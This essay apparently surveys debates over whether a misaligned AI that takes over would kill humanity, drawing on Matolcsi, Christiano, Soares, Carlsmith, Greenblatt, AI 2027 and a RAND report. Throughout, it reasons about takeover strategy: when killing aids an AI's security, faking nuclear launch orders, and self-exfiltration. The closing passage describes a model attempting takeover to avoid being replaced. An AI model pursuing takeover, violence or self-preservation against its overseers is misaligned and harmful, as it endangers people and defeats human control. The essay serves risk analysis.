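*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) tried to give even a completely indifferent AI a reason to spare people. It proposed that humanity, if it builds a safe superintelligence, should later run many convincing simulations of worlds in which an AI takes over. Simulated AIs that left people alone would get ten real planets, while those that harmed people would get, at best, a computer to run on.

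An AI that had just taken over the real world could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Sparing people would lose it one planet if it was in the real world but win it ten if it was in a simulation. An AI that valued every planet equally would therefore spare people if it thought the chance of being in a simulation was above 1 in 11. Matolcsi expected this chance to be high, because simulated takeovers would outnumber real ones.

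He assumes that the AI can deal with the danger of rivals without killing anyone. Under his rules, it has to make sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI, and then alter itself so that it will never harm people. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.

The offer would be much less effective during the takeover. If sparing people lowered the AI's chance of taking over the real world by a tenth of a percentage point, it would lose, on average, a thousandth of all the planets it could ever reach. Ten planets would not make up for that unless the AI was almost certain it was in a simulation. Matolcsi acknowledged that his plan was "definitely not a surefire defense" and that violence during a takeover could be especially deadly. He proposed to reduce the reward as the AI killed more people, but still to give it two planets if it permanently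 left some people free.

Matolcsi said that others had suggested versions of the idea since 2007, including Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, and that Soares had raised objections to it. Soares thought humanity's chance of success might be far too small for the promise to be worth much. If success required 75 coin tosses to come up heads, the chance would be about 1 in 38 sextillion, and the survivors couldn't buy even one star for people in the worlds that failed. Matolcsi did not believe the chance was nearly so low. He also thought the AI should consider how likely success had looked 200 years ago, before events had settled so much.

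Soares also suspected that successful humans would rather use their planets for something else. Matolcsi answered that some people, including himself, would gladly use planets this way. If Soares and Yudkowsky really thought humanity should refuse, he wrote, they should stop warning parents that AI would kill their children without mentioning that humanity could reduce the risk with few resources. Shulman had made a similar complaint the year before.

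A related hope is trade with distant civilisations. Soares thought an AI might record people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the recordings. But he attributed any rescue to the aliens' compassion, and doubted they would spend their resources on us when there are so many other things to care about. Christiano gave more weight to arguments that AIs would cooperate with distant or hypothetical civilisations when doing so took so little of the AIs' resources.

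### What each side conceded

Christiano thought that arguments against AI kindness might reduce its probability to about 50 per cent or somewhat lower, and objected only to putting it near zero. Soares conceded more than he had in his essay. In the second exchange of 2023, he said he was moving somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and "warp them" instead of killing them, and that the argument supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He wasn't sure he would go above 90 per cent confidence in his own view. He also considered adding footnotes to say that "everyone will die" did not rule out someone later running a copy of their minds. Yudkowsky said he sometimes raised the possibility of an AI storing people and selling them to aliens a billion years later.

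Christiano and Soares conceded less about when killing people would make an AI safer. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano allowed that a weak AI might kill billions of people because it could not otherwise be sure they were harmless. Soares did not dispute Christiano's estimate of how little a very powerful AI would need to protect itself from people. He defended the prediction that such an AI would kill people by saying it would not care about them at all.

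## How much of the expected killing is now put down to security?

Joseph Carlsmith published *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* in 2021, two years before Christiano and Soares argued over whether a victorious AI would kill people. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. The catastrophe in his report is that AIs permanently take power from nearly all of humanity. Many people might die in the process, but his case for worry would still hold if everyone survived.

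### A catastrophe without deaths

Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and guessed how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AIs that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power is good for | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
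| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these together gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

None of the steps involves killing. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This could include a future in which AIs keep people comfortable but make every important decision. To forecast extinction, he would need a seventh step, the probability that AIs that have taken power then kill everyone. If that probability were 25 per cent, as Ryan Greenblatt later estimated, Carlsmith's 5 per cent chance of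 catastrophe would include about a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

Killing comes up in Carlsmith's list of the means an AI could use to gain power. The capacity to destroy is last in the list, after hacking, money, persuasion and control of automated factories, and it includes surveillance and confinement as well as weapons. He gives his version of the interference argument in a footnote, where he says an AI need not hate people or want their atoms to harm them. Harming them might be useful to it if they threaten its goals or compete with it for power and resources.

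So Carlsmith set aside Yudkowsky's reason, that an AI could use people's atoms for something else, and kept the one MIRI treats as secondary, that it would kill to prevent interference. He also claimed less for this reason, saying only that harm "might" be useful, not that an AI would kill everyone. He pointed out that an AI could gain most of its power peacefully, for example by selling things people want. Its makers might also succeed in training it not to hurt people but fail to stop it from seeking power. Such an AI would take over without giving human lives too little weight, which is the last condition of the interference argument.

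Carlsmith mentions critics who think the case for worrying about AI has drifted over the years. He replies that its basic argument, that powerful agents with bad goals would have reason to disempower people, has stayed much the same. That is a fair description of the motive, but the predicted outcome has changed. Yudkowsky in 2006 and Bostrom in 2014 described how people would die, while Carlsmith is concerned with people losing power. Proof that a secure AI would spare humanity would be a strong reply to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but it would not affect Carlsmith's argument.

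Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, also separated dying from having a bad future. He gave a 22 per cent chance that people build AIs that take over and an 11 per cent chance that most people die because of a takeover. This implies a 50 per cent chance that a takeover kills most people, which matches the rough figure he gave in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* that month.

### Adding up Greenblatt's estimates

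Greenblatt had argued for some time that a takeover would probably not kill everyone, although he thought it could easily kill a billion people. He wrote notes estimating how many deaths each cause would account for, because someone else's figures seemed to him much too low. His own guess is that a takeover would kill about 50 per cent of people "in expectation", and that the chance of extinction is about 25 per cent. The first figure is an average over all the ways a takeover might go, so a coin toss between killing everyone and killing nobody would also give 50 per cent.

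He started with industrial expansion, which covers the resource and side-effect arguments. He thought the AIs were 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because others would reward them for it. He thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because several AIs were racing to expand. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 per cent.

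Greenblatt raised this figure for two reasons. He gave a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, and he thought some AIs might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate was a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people it kills |
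|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| Killing to win or keep power | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | 25%, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill people or to remake them | 4% | About 6% |

The 6 per cent in the last row is calculated from Greenblatt's figures. He gave an 8 per cent chance of many deaths from this cause, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction, and the calculation assumes that half of humanity dies in the other cases.

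The condition in the middle row prevents these figures from simply adding up. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is

1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 22%

This total chance of extinction is close to the 25 per cent that Greenblatt gives. Without any killing to win or keep power, it would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.96), or about 18 per cent. Killing for security therefore adds about 4 percentage points, less than a fifth of the total.

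Security now accounts for a much larger share of the expected deaths. On average, 70 per cent of people survive the expansion, 75 per cent of those survive the struggle for power, and 94 per cent of those survive the AIs' other wishes, which leaves 49 per cent alive. If the AIs never killed for power, 66 per cent would be alive, so killing for security adds 17 percentage points to the death rate, or about a third of the expected deaths. Security could account for up to half if each death were counted towards whatever killed the person first. Most of the struggle for power comes before most of the expansion, and some of the people it kills would otherwise have died in the expansion.

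The gap between the two results is what one would expect if an AI that kills for safety stops once the survivors are harmless. Greenblatt's 25 per cent is an average of very different outcomes, since he says a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. In one hypothetical breakdown that fits his figures, 5 per cent of takeovers kill everyone for the sake of power, 30 per cent kill two thirds of humanity, and the rest kill no one.

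His category of killing for power is also broader than the interference argument. It includes deaths in failed takeovers, and there could be many of these if many separate AIs try. But his expansion category includes the killing of people who "mildly get in the way" of the AIs' industry, and a defender of the interference argument might attribute some of those deaths to interference.

All these figures are personal judgements, since there are no past AI takeovers to check them against, and Greenblatt described his notes as low-effort. In replies to readers, he put the chance that AIs would care enough about people of their own accord at 35 per cent in one place and roughly 50 per cent in another. One reader complained of not knowing how seriously to take such percentages, and another suggested asking whether they would change anyone's strategy if they were true. Greenblatt thought people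 should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25 per cent of humanity or 90 per cent, because losing control would be terrible either way.

He later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction to about 25 per cent. Much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction, such as whether a person whose mind the AI has copied without permission is dead. With the new extinction figure and everything else unchanged, the total chance of extinction is about 32 per cent, of which killing for power adds less than 4 points.

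### Would killing help an AI take over?

Some readers thought that Greenblatt had underestimated how likely an AI would be to kill for power. One commenter on his notes called this by far the most plausible route to extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a competing AI. Once it had enough robots to do without people, it could release an engineered virus, which would make the rest of its plan much simpler. The interference argument is strongest at this stage.

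Greenblatt replied that coups usually kill few people, and that plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Several readers found the comparison weak. Plotters want a population to govern and need other countries to keep buying their exports, so a massacre would destroy much of what they hoped to gain. An AI with its own robots would have neither reason to avoid one.

His stronger reply was that mass killing makes the outcome less predictable and may provoke a more forceful response, while an AI that waits can gain power steadily. He took his example from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, AIs persuade governments to let them run more and more of the economy, then kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, when people have become an obstacle to further building. Greenblatt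 pointed out that the killing made almost no difference to the AIs' chances of taking over, because they had effectively done so already. He thought that killing people any earlier would have put the AIs' plan at risk. By his classification, those deaths belong under industrial expansion.

*AI 2027* is a story, so the timing of the killing is invented, but it illustrates a difficulty for anyone who expects an AI to kill for security. If the AI's power grows smoothly and nobody stops it, killing is too dangerous at first and unnecessary later. The AI needs a reason to hurry, such as a planned shutdown or another AI that may act first. One reader emphasised that if several misaligned AIs exist, each has an incentive to take over before the others do, even with a risky plan, and that the quickest plan might be to start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear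 war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

He also asked whether killing 90 per cent of people would improve an AI's chances any more than killing 30 per cent. The interference argument does not settle this in general. If the first 30 per cent included most soldiers, engineers and officials, the additional deaths might add little. But if the virus spread on its own, they would take no extra effort.

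### An estimate with almost no middle

A LessWrong user who disagreed with Greenblatt argued in 2026 that an AI would probably kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. The estimates were:

- a 29 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny, powerless remnant
- an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people
- a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent

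These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. The critic estimated that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of humanity on average. The figures give the same result if the first two groups are the takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 89 per cent.

The critic's main reason was that people would fight back. Greenblatt's estimates include worlds where industry kills billions while others live on, perhaps in shelters. According to the critic, people would resist desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. On this view, the side-effect argument becomes the interference argument, because an AI whose industry endangers people gives them a reason to attack it. Billions could die while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to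 overpower them without killing them, but not enough to prevent the deaths its factories caused.

This is a good objection to scenarios in which people wait passively to die, but it does not show that an AI would exterminate them. Resistance gives an AI a reason to kill only if the resistance might succeed, and an AI able to boil the oceans openly may already be too strong for people to stop. It could also end the resistance without killing everyone, by destroying armies, power grids and factories.

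The critic argued that partial extermination is unlikely by comparing it with airliner crashes. About half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the people on board, because that happens only within a narrow range of speeds and angles. But an AI that kills to protect itself has a purpose, unlike a crash, and could stop once it had achieved that purpose, even if some people were still alive. The comparison works better for runaway heating, which kills people for as long as it continues.

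The critic also doubted that a hostile AI would calculate so carefully. When present systems defy people, the critic wrote, they often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious character. A superintelligence that inherited this fault might kill people even when doing so endangered it. If so, we could not predict much about its behavior from what it stood to gain by killing or sparing them, and security would not explain the deaths.

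### How hard it is to kill everyone

All these estimates assume that an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined that assumption in a 2025 report. Vermeer described the subject for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which ran under the claim that a little maths shows it would not be that easy. For instance, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

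The RAND team looked for ways an AI might cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, but they did not rule out extinction. They thought an AI would need to aim for extinction, hide its plans, and keep operating after the society that maintained its machines had collapsed.

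These difficulties matter much less if the AI is killing for security. It would gain little from hunting down the last 800,000 people if they had no chip factories, armies or working power grid. The report therefore gives a reason to expect such killing to stop short of extinction, but not to expect few deaths. One critic found its conclusion about nuclear winter "hardly comforting" for the same reason.

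The RAND findings also apply less well to a superintelligence. The team assumed that robots would need much more development before they could spread diseases, but a superintelligence might do that development itself. It could also cause extinction without aiming to, if its industry left the survivors of a plague with nowhere to live. Greenblatt estimates that most of the extinction risk comes from this kind of industrial expansion.

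### Warnings that give no reason

Vermeer's article quotes a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The statement compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no reason why an AI would kill anyone. People could therefore sign it whether they feared rogue machines or human misuse of AI, so their signatures are not evidence that they accept the interference argument.

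*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives reasons why an AI would kill humanity, but reviewers often disputed an earlier step in the argument. The Spectator's reviewer thought an AI would be vulnerable while it still depended on people. The philosopher William MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 40 per cent, well below what the book implies. He therefore preferred many partial safeguards, including ways of slowing AI progress, to relying entirely on a global ban. Someone can share MacAskill's view and still agree with the book about what an AI would do after winning.

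Greenblatt disputed that part as well. He thought that if a superintelligence with almost completely alien goals took over, there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance that "we all die" would be a good description of the result. The moderator who featured his notes on LessWrong's front page disagreed with their conclusion but wanted readers to see an alternative to the book's. Greenblatt replied that he found it somewhat sad there was no better post on the subject to feature.

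A reader who answered him at length gave at most about a 25 per cent chance that an AI's own niceness would save people, and personally put the figure much lower. The reader argued that a little concern might not be enough, because the AI might also care slightly about an enormous number of other things and lack the resources to satisfy them all, or might save people if everything else were equal but always prefer some other use for their solar system. Both objections are about resources, and the two of them said little about whether people would still pose a threat, even in a long exchange about whether a takeover would kill everyone.

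### What a small poll asked

In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked EA Forum users to choose the mildest outcome they would call doom. About 80 per cent of the 21 respondents did not count losing control to AI as doom. Twelve people estimated the chance that advanced AI causes mass loss of life, with a median of 15 per cent. The median was also 15 per cent for humanity losing power without mass deaths, though some of the later questions drew only five to seven answers. We can learn almost nothing about what most people or most experts think from such small samples of volunteers from one forum.

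In one of the listed outcomes, an AI takes control without bloodshed and creates a surveillance state to stop people from building a competing AI, while human welfare rises rapidly. The AI has the same motive as in the version of the interference argument about rival AIs, but it relies on surveillance, which Soares thought would be harder than killing everyone. Most respondents would not have called this outcome doom, but it would count as a catastrophe in Carlsmith's report if people never regained power.

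One commenter argued that such outcomes are unstable because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead". The poll's author replied that humans let many other species live even though those species are small obstacles.

A commenter who put the chance of mass death at 15 per cent thought it unlikely that an AI would feel "so threatened by us" that it would cause extinction. The commenter worried more about the short working life of AI models. A model that expects its makers to replace it within about a year might attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail, and might use or threaten violence. One that had copied itself to safety could wait until it was strong enough to take control with less violence. However, a failed attempt might warn people of the danger in time.
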